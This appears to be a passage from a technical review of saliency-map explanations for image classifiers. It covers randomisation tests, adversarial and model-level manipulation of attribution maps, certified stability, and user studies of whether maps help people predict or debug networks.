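If 90% of the pixels in the original map fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map is spread evenly over ten bins, its entropy is 2.30, and the score is about 6. A program that returns the same kind of noise for every network now scores about zero instead of getting the best score.

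However, the score has a new weakness, because a histogram contains no information about position. If randomisation moved every highlight from the dog to the sky without changing the values, the score would still be zero.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and data set. No method was consistently the best, and none of the maps became as disordered as random noise, even when every weight was random. They conclude that all the methods perform poorly in absolute terms. Random noise is a very high standard, since a random convolutional network still responds to edges and other structure in the image, and a faithful map of it might show that structure too.

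### Current use, and how to read a result

Researchers still use both the old and new forms of the test. *REPEAT* (2024) uses the efficient version because the original takes so much computing, and applies it to estimates of how uncertain an explanation is. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, combines it with a check that compares the maps for two different classes. This is a sensible addition, because the efficient version doesn't test whether a map depends on the class.

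Other papers use the test when introducing a new method. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises a network from the top and from the bottom, and reports that the structure in its maps disappears once the first layer is randomised either way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the weight test as a measure of fidelity to the model, applicable to any explanation with a suitable similarity measure. In 2026, *FedXCrop* still used the original cascade, and Sarpong and Commey's checklist does not specify which version to use.

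Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to answer yes or no to whether randomisation affects the map, and not to rank the methods that pass by degree of similarity. In the 2023 version of their paper, they add that tuning a method's settings to lower the similarity could select noisier maps.

Failing a randomisation test is most informative when the randomisation has changed the class scores and the comparison keeps the signs of the values in the maps. Guided backpropagation's failure on VGG-16 with a random output layer meets both conditions, and the network has no skip connections that could preserve the scores. This failure therefore rules out these maps as explanations of a choice between classes. A high SSIM between absolute-value maps of ResNet-34 would establish much less, because the shared photograph and the computation that survives randomisation could both produce it.

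Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map depends in some way on the weights, and only if noise can be ruled out as the explanation. Researchers can also design a method to pass. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, modify gradient times input by computing a map for every class and comparing the values at each pixel. Their method keeps a positive value in the predicted class's map only if no other class has a higher value at that pixel, and a negative value only if no other class has a lower one. It sets the rest to zero, so if a pixel has a value of 3 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", the map for "cat" shows zero there.

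In a random network with 1,000 classes, the predicted class would keep only about one pixel in 500, so the map should be almost blank. Gupta and Arora found nearly blank maps when they randomised any single layer of VGG-19. A blank map is a useful warning to a viewer, and the competition removes pixels that support another class more strongly. But random gradients would produce a blank map because there are so many classes, so passing the test is not evidence that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the ones the network used. Gupta and Arora support those pixels with a theoretical argument that much of the original map should survive, and with their own judgement that the pictures are about as good as those from gradient times input.

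## Changing the map without changing the prediction

In a randomisation test, researchers destroy what a network has learned and check whether its maps change. From 2017, other researchers kept the output the same, or nearly the same, and tried to change the map by re-encoding the data, altering the image slightly or retraining the network.

### A constant shift

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to every input and corrected the network to compensate. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b, the bias, is a fixed number. If every input x becomes x + m, the bias has to become b − w·m:

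w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The first layer then outputs the same values as before, so the class scores stay the same. The weights have not changed, so the gradient is also the same.

Take a single unit with w = (2, 1) and b = 0, and add m = (0, 5) to every input:

| | Original | Shifted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Bias | 0 | −5 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
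| Gradient × input | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |

With gradient times input, the second feature goes from no importance to the highest, although the two networks agree on every input.

Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 units. They shifted the brightness scale from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], and both versions were 98.3% accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two versions, but gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different ones. SmoothGrad was as stable as whichever method it averaged.

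Kindermans and colleagues could also choose the shift to produce a particular picture. If the shift m is the desired map divided by the gradient, minus the image, then gradient times input gives exactly the desired map for that image. They made the map of a digit show a hand-drawn cat this way, limiting the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible. They point out that a person would notice the cat, but that it is unclear how anyone would notice a similar manipulation in audio or text.

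### Should the baseline shift too?

One reply is that gradient times input compares the input with zero, which represents a different input after the shift. In the example, (0, 0) in the new encoding corresponds to (0, −5) in the old one. Compared with that input, the second feature does contribute 5. If the baseline shifts with the data, from (0, 0) to (0, 5), the difference from the baseline is (1, 0) again and the attribution is (2, 0).

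Integrated Gradients gives the same map before and after the shift if m is added to both the input and the baseline. The difference between them stays the same, and the corrected network has the same gradients along the shifted path as the original network had along the old one. In the digit experiment, the maps were identical with a black baseline because black moved from 0 to −1 along with every other pixel value.

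Kindermans and colleagues report that even with a black baseline, the maps changed when the shift was a checkerboard or the cat. But they defined black as a uniform image at the lowest value in the data. Adding a checkerboard to every image turns the original black image into a checkerboard too, so the uniform image is a different baseline. If they had shifted the original baseline along with the images, the maps would have stayed identical here too.

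The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Integrated Gradients, though it confirms that a default baseline of zero makes the map depend on the encoding. Nielsen and colleagues list the method as failing this test in their tutorial's table, but add in the text that the result may depend on the baseline.

### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed the image and kept the network fixed. They tested gradient maps, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet network, classified correctly. In the main examples, each pixel value could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their program changed the image in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that altered the map most. It then kept the image whose map had changed most among those that still had the original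 predicted class. For a photograph of a trailer truck, this moved the highlights to a cloud above the truck.

Random changes also affected the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered each pixel by 8 at random, the maps before and after shared fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels on average. Two unrelated maps of this size would share about 2%. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so this measure exaggerates what a viewer would notice. Deliberate changes were far more effective than random ones. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

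Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Their program searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖map(x′) − target‖² + γ‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between them. The target was the map of another photograph, so a picture of a dog could receive the map of a cat. The experiment used 100 photographs for each of six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, and their maps closely resembled the targets. VGG-16 gave every altered photograph the same classification as its original, and the median change in its output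 was about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

### How the gradient can turn while the score stays level

All images with the same score form a surface. With only two inputs, this surface is a curve, like a contour on a hiking map. The gradient is always at right angles to the contour. Moving along the contour leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient turns as the contour bends.

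Suppose the score is a² + b², so its contours are circles. At (0.1, 0) the gradient is (0.2, 0), and at (0, 0.1) it is (0, 0.2). The points are only 0.14 apart and both have a score of 0.01, but a gradient map would highlight only a at the first point and only b at the second. On a circle with 100 times the radius, moving the same distance would turn the gradient by less than one degree.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that when the gradient is scaled to length 1, its change is at most the largest curvature of the surface times the distance travelled along it. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, and the gradient jumps at each edge. The toy network from earlier, S = h1 − 2·h2 + 5·h3, has a score of 2 at both (1.01, 1.03) and (0.97, 0.96), but its gradient is (3, −1) at the first and (8, −6) at the second.

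Ghorbani and colleagues add that maps are easier to manipulate when there are more inputs. They consider a score g(w·x), where g is a curved function. If every input changes by a small amount ε in the direction that raises w·x, then w·x rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For equal weights whose squares add up to 1, this sum is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The maps of CIFAR-10 images were indeed harder to manipulate.

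In this simple model, however, the gradient is always a multiple of w, so every pixel's value changes by the same factor and the map looks the same once scaled for display. The highlights can move only if the network has at least two units with different weights.

### Smoothing the edges

As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map from a copy of the network in which a smooth function, the softplus, replaces each ReLU:

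softplus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx))

With a large β, the softplus is almost a ReLU, and a smaller β rounds off the corner. When a unit's input rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while that of a softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.4975 to 0.5025. The limit on how much the gradient can change is proportional to β.

With β around 1, the maps of manipulated images again resembled the original maps. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps worked much less well. For a network with a single unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies, if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped curve. The method needs only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each copy.

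The drawback is that the map now describes a different network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how different it can be. They trained ResNet50 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and then replaced its ReLUs. The maps became almost perfectly stable, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, the level expected from guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues use the original network for the prediction, so users would not see this drop, even though the map could come from a network that can't do the task.

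### Training a network to show a chosen map

An attacker who controls the network doesn't need to touch the images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued the training of three ImageNet networks with an added penalty on their maps. In one version, the penalty was low only if the map highlighted the border of the image, whatever the image showed. These are the results when they aimed this at Grad-CAM:

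| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Grad-CAM maps fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

The last column covers 10,000 photographs that the networks had not trained on, and depends on a threshold that Heo and colleagues chose. They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images containing both. The swap succeeded for about 95% of images with VGG19 and LRP, but almost never with DenseNet121.

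The retraining might have changed what the networks rely on, so the new maps could be right. Heo and colleagues checked this with a deletion test on a DenseNet121 they had trained to hide the most important pixels from its map. Removing pixels in the order given by the original map affected the original and altered networks almost equally. Removing them in the order given by the new map had less effect than removing pixels at random. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same parts of the image, and its map was wrong.

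Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why gradient maps can be manipulated so freely. Real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and training determines a classifier's scores only on that fraction. Most directions in which an image can change lead away from real photographs, and the gradient in those directions can be almost anything. If the data vary in d directions out of D, then for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier with identical outputs on the data and a gradient map close to the target. After scaling, the mean squared error between the two maps is at most d/D.

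Their loan example needs only three features. The original classifier has a weight of 0.9 for gender (−1 for women, 1 for men) and 0.1 for income, so it discriminates heavily. The bank then adds taxes paid, which are always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. For a woman with an income of 1, the products of value and weight are:

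| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Altered classifier | −0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | −0.8 |

Gender now looks negligible in the explanation. Anders and colleagues also trained image networks so that the map of every image showed the number 42. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps and the target was about 0.8, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

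Anders and colleagues propose removing from each map the part that points away from the data. In the loan example, this gives both classifiers the same map. For images, a program has to estimate the relevant directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10. They say that doing this for ImageNet is challenging and takes a lot of computation.

### What an auditor can conclude from maps

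Heo and colleagues imagine a regulator examining a system that predicts people's income. The developer knows that the system relies on race and sex, and retrains it to hide this reliance instead of removing it. In their experiment on census data, the explanations no longer showed the two features, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. A regulator who sees only the altered system's explanations cannot compare them with the original ones.

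Checking a second explanation method would sometimes reveal the problem. The altered ResNet50 in the table fooled Grad-CAM on 97.3% of images but LRP, computed at a late layer, on only 0.8%. However, a determined developer could fool several methods with a single network, as Anders and colleagues did with the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM was fooled even though it had passed a randomisation test. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, and doing so convincingly lowered VGG19's top-five accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

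An auditor who can run the model can change the applicant's gender from −1 to 1 and see the score rise by 1.8 for both loan classifiers, whatever their maps look like. This check would miss a model that infers gender from other features, but it measures the model's behaviour directly. Anders and colleagues conclude that explanations should not serve as proof that a decision process is fair. A map that highlights race may still justify an investigation, since a developer has little reason to fake one.

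### Does a fragile map misdescribe the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a gradient map can change this easily and still be faithful. The gradient correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one particular image, both before and after the change. The map changes abruptly because the network's sensitivity does. In the toy network, (3, −1) and (8, −6) are both correct gradients, and a method that gave the same gradient at both points would be wrong at one of them. Baehrens and colleagues had defended gradients near outlying training examples in the same way.

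The defence is sound, but it only justifies reading a map as a gradient. A viewer who sees a highlighted cloud will probably think that the network needed the cloud to recognise the truck, and even a stable gradient can't show that. Maps from guided backpropagation and LRP can't be defended as exact gradients, because these methods don't compute the true gradient.

The loan classifier is a harder case because its new weights accurately describe the function it computes but give a misleading picture of how the bank treats people. Raising income without raising taxes would change the score enormously, but no applicant has that combination, and among real applicants the two terms always cancel.

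Stability does not establish faithfulness either, since a program that returns the same picture for every image is perfectly stable. Some researchers nevertheless include stability in their definition of faithfulness. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a reproduction study, calls a vision transformer "faithful" if its predictions and explanations both withstand such attacks. It supports the earlier finding that adding noise to an image and then removing the noise before the network processes the image makes the explanations more stable.

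Fragility is a practical problem even when the map describes the network exactly. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans look identical but their maps highlight different places, the doctor can't rely on the map to choose the site.

### Newer networks

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested whether ordinary training choices can reduce the curvature. For each image, they searched for the small change that turned the map furthest without changing the output much. They then scaled the original and changed maps to length 1 and measured the distance between them, so 0 means the same direction and 2 means opposite directions. For ResNet50 the average distance was 0.61, an angle of about 35 degrees, though it varied widely. Training with a larger learning rate reduced the average to 0.10, or about 6 degrees, and accuracy rose from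 77% to 83%.

Their explanation is that large steps make it hard for training to settle where the error has high curvature with respect to the weights. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that lower curvature with respect to the weights also means lower curvature with respect to the inputs. Penalising steep gradients directly worked about as well but made training about four times slower.

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, started at 0.11 and improved to 0.07. But the gains often disappeared for attention maps, which are often used to explain transformers and show how much weight the network gives to each patch of the image. Attention weights normally have to add up to 1. Weights that stay spread evenly can change only slightly, but a network that puts all its weight on one patch can switch to another. A change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) is a distance of 0.28, while a change from (1,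 0) to (0, 1) is 1.41. Larger learning rates made this problem worse by concentrating the attention. Removing the requirement that the weights add up to 1 restored the gains with one choice of activation function, but it rules out reusing existing trained weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch on small data sets, so it is unknown whether the results hold for large pretrained models.

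*eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack on pretrained ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 models, with explanations from gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT. The transformer's predictions changed less than those of ResNet-18, but its explanations did not seem similarly robust.

### Certified stability

The studies above tried particular attacks, and a map that survives one attack may fail against a better one. A certificate is a guarantee against every change up to a given size. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, compute one for each pixel:

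1. Add random noise to the image 100 times and draw a map each time.
2. In each map, mark the highest-ranked pixels, such as the top 30%, as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it gets the same mark more than 75% of the time. Leave the others undecided.

At their standard noise level, a certified pixel keeps its mark with 99.9% confidence under any change to the image of size up to 0.10. Size here is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values. The guarantee applies to the majority result over noisy copies of the image, not to a single ordinary map.

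A size of 0.10 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for such certificates, it allows every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image to change by less than a tenth of one brightness level. The changes of 8 levels that Ghorbani and colleagues used have a size of about 12. Guaranteeing stability against larger changes requires more noise, which makes most maps less stable. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticise earlier certificates as overly conservative and dependent on heavy smoothing. They offer a probabilistic guarantee and find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability.

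Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, including ViT-B/16. On ResNet-18, they could certify hardly any pixels in maps computed at the input level with the gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. LRP and RISE did much better. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the effect on the output.

The gradient and guided backpropagation were among the most stable methods when computed at the last spatial layer. Anani and colleagues then combined four photographs of different classes into one image and checked whether the certified important pixels lay in the photograph of the class being explained. For these two methods, they did so about as often as expected by chance. On ResNet-18, the maps were stable because they showed almost the same grid pattern every time.

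## Can people predict or debug a network from its maps?

A map can be stable and depend on the network's weights, yet be of no use to the person looking at it. A randomisation test can rule out an unsuitable method in advance, but only an experiment with people can show whether a map helps them. Such experiments measure four different outcomes, which summaries often merge:

| Outcome | What researchers record |
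| --- | --- |
| Liking | Ratings or rankings of the map itself |
| Trust | How willing people are to rely on the network |
| Prediction | How often people correctly forecast the network's output |
| Decisions | How often people reach the right answer or verdict |

People's liking and trust can rise while their predictions and decisions stay the same. More trust is not always an improvement, because people should trust a bad network less.

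### Ratings of sufficiency and trust

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, kept the plain gradient map and varied how they trained the network. They trained one version normally and a second adversarially, using images altered slightly to raise the network's error. For the third, they combined adversarial training with a step that blurs the feature maps near the input.

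They recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps without knowing which network they came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students said whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. The table sets their average ratings beside the networks' accuracy on unaltered images:

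| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, blurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy, pictures of clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about one standard deviation, a large effect. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the blurred network's map the most comprehensible, and only 15% chose the ordinary network's.

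The students therefore trusted the adversarially trained network a point more, although it was about ten percentage points less accurate. It classified 54% of attacked photographs correctly, compared with 5% for the ordinary network, so the extra trust would be justified if deliberate attacks were the main worry. But the students could not have based their trust on these figures, because a gradient map doesn't show them.

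The ratings are also weak evidence of faithfulness. In a deletion test, the gradient maps of the three networks scored 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 on the photographs, and 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 on the clothing. These differences are small compared with the change in the ratings. One student praised a map because it "better matches the object", which is a judgement of plausibility.

The clearer maps may still reflect a real difference between the networks. SmoothGrad changes only the map, but here training changed the network itself, which may now rely more on the shapes of objects. The ratings cannot show whether it does. Bhusal and colleagues also did not ask the students to predict an output or find an error, so the study measures liking and trust but not prediction or decisions.

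*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) measured liking differently, in a study of artworks. It examined CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text and that some art platforms use for search. The 33 participants marked where they saw a given concept, such as a snake, in a painting, then ranked seven kinds of map by how well each matched their marks. A method designed for CLIP and two others ranked well, while Grad-CAM and two of its variants ranked near the bottom.

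Such a match helps someone searching a collection see where the snake is, but its usefulness depends on the viewer being right. In a Botticelli painting of several mourning women, participants often marked the wrong women as the Virgin Mary, so a map that located her correctly would have matched their marks less well. Participants also disagreed widely about where to find abstract concepts such as "lustful".

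### Guessing which object a map explains

A more objective test is to hide the text a map was made for and ask people to guess it. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) did this for CLIP and similar models in *Disentangling Hallucinations*. They wanted to correct a common fault, in which the map for "sheep" highlights a dog in a photograph with no sheep.

Their explanation starts from the way CLIP represents text, as a vector of length 1. Related words have vectors that point in partly the same direction. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 0) and the one for "sheep" is (0.6, 0.8). Many methods produce a map that is, at least approximately, linear in the text vector, so

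map for "sheep" = 0.6 × map for "dog" + 0.8 × map for what is specific to "sheep"

The first term highlights the dog. The value 0.6 is realistic, since the average similarity between the names of two ImageNet classes is 0.59. To correct this, Bilgiç and colleagues remove from the "sheep" vector whatever it shares with a list of related concepts. In the example, this leaves (0, 1), and the dog disappears from the map.

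They tested the correction on 200 people from 21 countries, using five attribution methods and 50 photographs that each contained at least two kinds of object. Each person saw 30 maps, some corrected and some not, plus one as an attention check. For each map, participants chose between two objects in the photograph and "none of them". They also rated their confidence and, after seeing the right answer, how well the map had worked.

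The correction made the maps easier to identify, and all three measures rose with it. Based on the published test statistics, it accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy once the effect of the attribution method is set aside, and about 2% of the variation in confidence. The choice of method mattered more, at about 15%.

This is useful to anyone who needs different maps for different objects, and a method such as guided backpropagation would probably do badly on the task. But the test measures whether participants can identify the text used to produce a map, not whether they understand what the network did with that text. Someone could cut out the named object by hand and produce maps that every participant identified correctly.

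The uncorrected map might be the more faithful one. CLIP scores "sheep" with the whole vector, including the part it shares with "dog". If the dog raises that score, a map that highlights the dog is correct. The corrected map is closer to an explanation of why the image is scored as "sheep" rather than "dog". Bilgiç and colleagues checked faithfulness by adding and removing pixels while scoring the images with the original vectors. On a combined measure where higher is better, the correction did no harm and helped some methods. It raised Grad-CAM from 3.96 to 5.08 and left LeGrad, a method for transformers, at 6.6.

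### Forecasting a network's output

If people understand a network, they should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this on 64 people with technical backgrounds. The network, a version of VGG16, detected 20 kinds of object in photographs. For seven photographs, participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat, and for another seven, whether it would detect a horse. They earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

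For each forecast, participants could study 12 similar photographs and the network's results on them to learn how the network behaved. Half the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples. They never saw a map for the photograph whose result they were forecasting, because it would have given away part of the answer.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction in 14. Showing the network's class scores for the examples had no significant effect, and neither scores nor maps changed how confident people felt.

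Even 60.7% is below the 71% that a participant would have scored by always answering "yes", because the network classified ten of the 14 photographs as containing the animal. Participants did not know this proportion and mostly expected the network to be correct, but it was correct for only six photographs.

The average may hide a more encouraging result. Alqaraawi and colleagues give two sets of figures for the photographs that the network got wrong, one in their results and one in their conclusion. The two sets are consistent if the first covers everyone and the second only the people who saw maps. The remaining figures then follow by subtraction:

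| What the network did | Photographs | Correct forecasts with maps | Correct forecasts without maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected an animal that was there | 6 | 80% | 79% |
| Detected an animal that was not there | 4 | 49% | 45% |
| Missed an animal that was there | 4 | 44% | 30% |

On this reading, nearly all the benefit came from the network's errors, where users most need help. But this reading is only a reconstruction, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support conclusions about separate kinds of result. For example, they included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal.

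The maps changed what people paid attention to. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 84% of the features they named were ones a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% without maps. They mentioned the background and colour less often when they had maps. This shift could help people, but it could mislead them if the network also responds to contrast or lighting, which affect the whole image and have no specific location on a map.

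Knowing that a network responds to a horse's legs also isn't enough to predict how much the score would fall if grass hid them. When the network missed an animal, the map was usually almost blank, so it could not show what was missing. The results might differ for other methods, since this experiment used a common version of LRP, and Sixt and colleagues found that such maps hardly change with the class being explained.

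### Testers who judged by the labels

Debugging requires less information from a map than predicting a network's output does, because the user only has to notice that something is wrong. In a promising early demonstration, described by Alqaraawi and colleagues, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which wolves stood in snow and huskies did not. People first saw ten of its predictions without explanations, then the same ten with the important regions marked. Their trust in the classifier fell, as it should have. But there were only two classes, and the fault was easy to recognise.

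*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* covers a wider range of faults. Its 54 participants played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. These are the median ratings for three of the five networks:

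| Network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the network trained with wrong labels, but the main reason they gave was that its predictions were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting a network with a random output layer and one that had to classify breeds it wasn't trained on. Testers could have rejected all three networks without seeing a map.

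A network that relies on the background is a better test of the maps, because it can give the right labels as long as the backgrounds stay the same. The maps seem to have had some effect here, since most participants said that the map did not highlight the part they expected. The median rating was well below that of the sound network for two of the three kinds of map, but the same for Integrated Gradients. Opinions also varied more than for the other faults, and some participants still recommended the network. The study compares only kinds of map, so it can't show how people would have rated the same networks without maps.

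The maps did contain some evidence, so a lack of it does not fully explain the participants' uncertainty. In a separate experiment, the researchers pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when no animal was present. The researchers compared its maps with an ideal map that placed all importance on the background. For 13 of 15 attribution methods, the match was moderate, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70.

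The paper puts more weight on a second comparison, in which every method scored at least 0.78. This comparison is less convincing because its ideal map is built partly from the method's own map of the background alone. A method that traces the edges of any background, whatever the network has learned, would also score well.

Two other faults would have been hard to detect from the maps, even for a careful viewer. When the researchers trained one network with the right label for an image and another with the wrong label, the two maps of that image had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99. They also gave a picture of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to one trained on ImageNet. The two gradient maps looked fairly similar, with an SSIM of 0.57, although the rank correlation between them was about zero. A viewer could easily think the ImageNet network's map came from a network suited to the picture.

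The researchers acknowledge that the participants' reliance on labels may be specific to dogs. Most people can see that a poodle is not a bulldog. People who cannot judge the label might study the map more closely, or they might not be able to judge the map either.

### Why a map can confirm a known flaw and miss an unknown one

The researchers in the wolf and bird examples knew where to look because they had planted the flaw, but a developer usually does not know where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image.

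A small example shows why she might never find out. Suppose b measures something relevant in the bone, and t1 and t2 are the brightness of two pixels where the tag appears. The class scores of a sound network and a flawed one are

sound: S = 2b

flawed: S = 2b + 5 × ReLU(t1 + t2 − 1)

If the image has no tag, t1 and t2 are 0, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, and the unit is off. Both networks then have a gradient of 2 for b and 0 for the tag pixels, so their maps are identical. If the image has a tag, t1 and t2 are 1, the unit switches on, and the flawed network has a gradient of 5 for each tag pixel. The engineer can see the flaw only if she looks at the map for an image with a tag. In a network with several classes, she also has to draw the map for the class whose score the tag raises.

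Someone can arrange both conditions if they already suspect the tag. Otherwise, they may look at many maps without ever encountering both. Even when a map highlights the tag, it may be one of many bright spots, and the viewer has to recognise that it shouldn't affect the prediction.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class trained with the signal. They called a network flawed if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

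They then compared maps in three ways:

- **The user knows the signal.** Do the flawed network's maps of images with the signal highlight it? They did for tags and stripes, but much less clearly for blur.
- **The user doesn't know the signal.** Do the flawed and normal networks give different maps for images without it? None of the methods could reliably tell the two networks apart.
- **False alarms.** Do a normal network's maps highlight a signal that it ignores? They sometimes did.

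The result for blur shows that visibility matters as well as prior knowledge. A map that highlights a background looks the same whether the network responds to the blur, the colour or the objects there. The false alarms show that a highlighted tag doesn't prove there is a flaw, even for someone who was looking for it. Adding the tag to other images and counting the changed predictions gives much better evidence, though a map could still help people choose what to add.

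The user study was larger than the one in 2020 and included a group with no explanations. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned a random half of the participants about possible spurious signals. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, a list of the most influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept.

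Only TCAV helped people detect the flaw, and only when they had been warned and the signal was visible. The attribution methods could highlight a tag, but even people told to expect such signals did not use SmoothGrad maps effectively. TCAV may have done better because it gives a number for a named concept, such as the tag, and so leaves less for the user to interpret, though it can't find a flaw that nobody has thought to name.

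*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more hopefully that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing this ability across all types of explanation. The two conclusions are compatible if explanations contain traces of a flaw that people overlook. A program that compares explanations might then find flaws that a person looking at single maps would miss.

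### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Most users want to know whether to accept a particular answer from a network, rather than how to debug it. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. In HIVE, a 2022 set of experiments by Kim and colleagues, explanations that included Grad-CAM maps led people to trust predictions even when they were wrong, and did not enable people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

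Part of the difficulty is that seeing the network's answer strongly affects people's performance by itself. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews. Showing them the model's answer helped far more than highlighting important words, which helped only slightly. The highlights also increased people's trust in the model, even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

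Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. They gave 27 master's students puzzles in which one panel is missing from a grid of shapes. The students chose a panel unaided, then saw the AI's choice, and finally saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each step:

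| | Unaided | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

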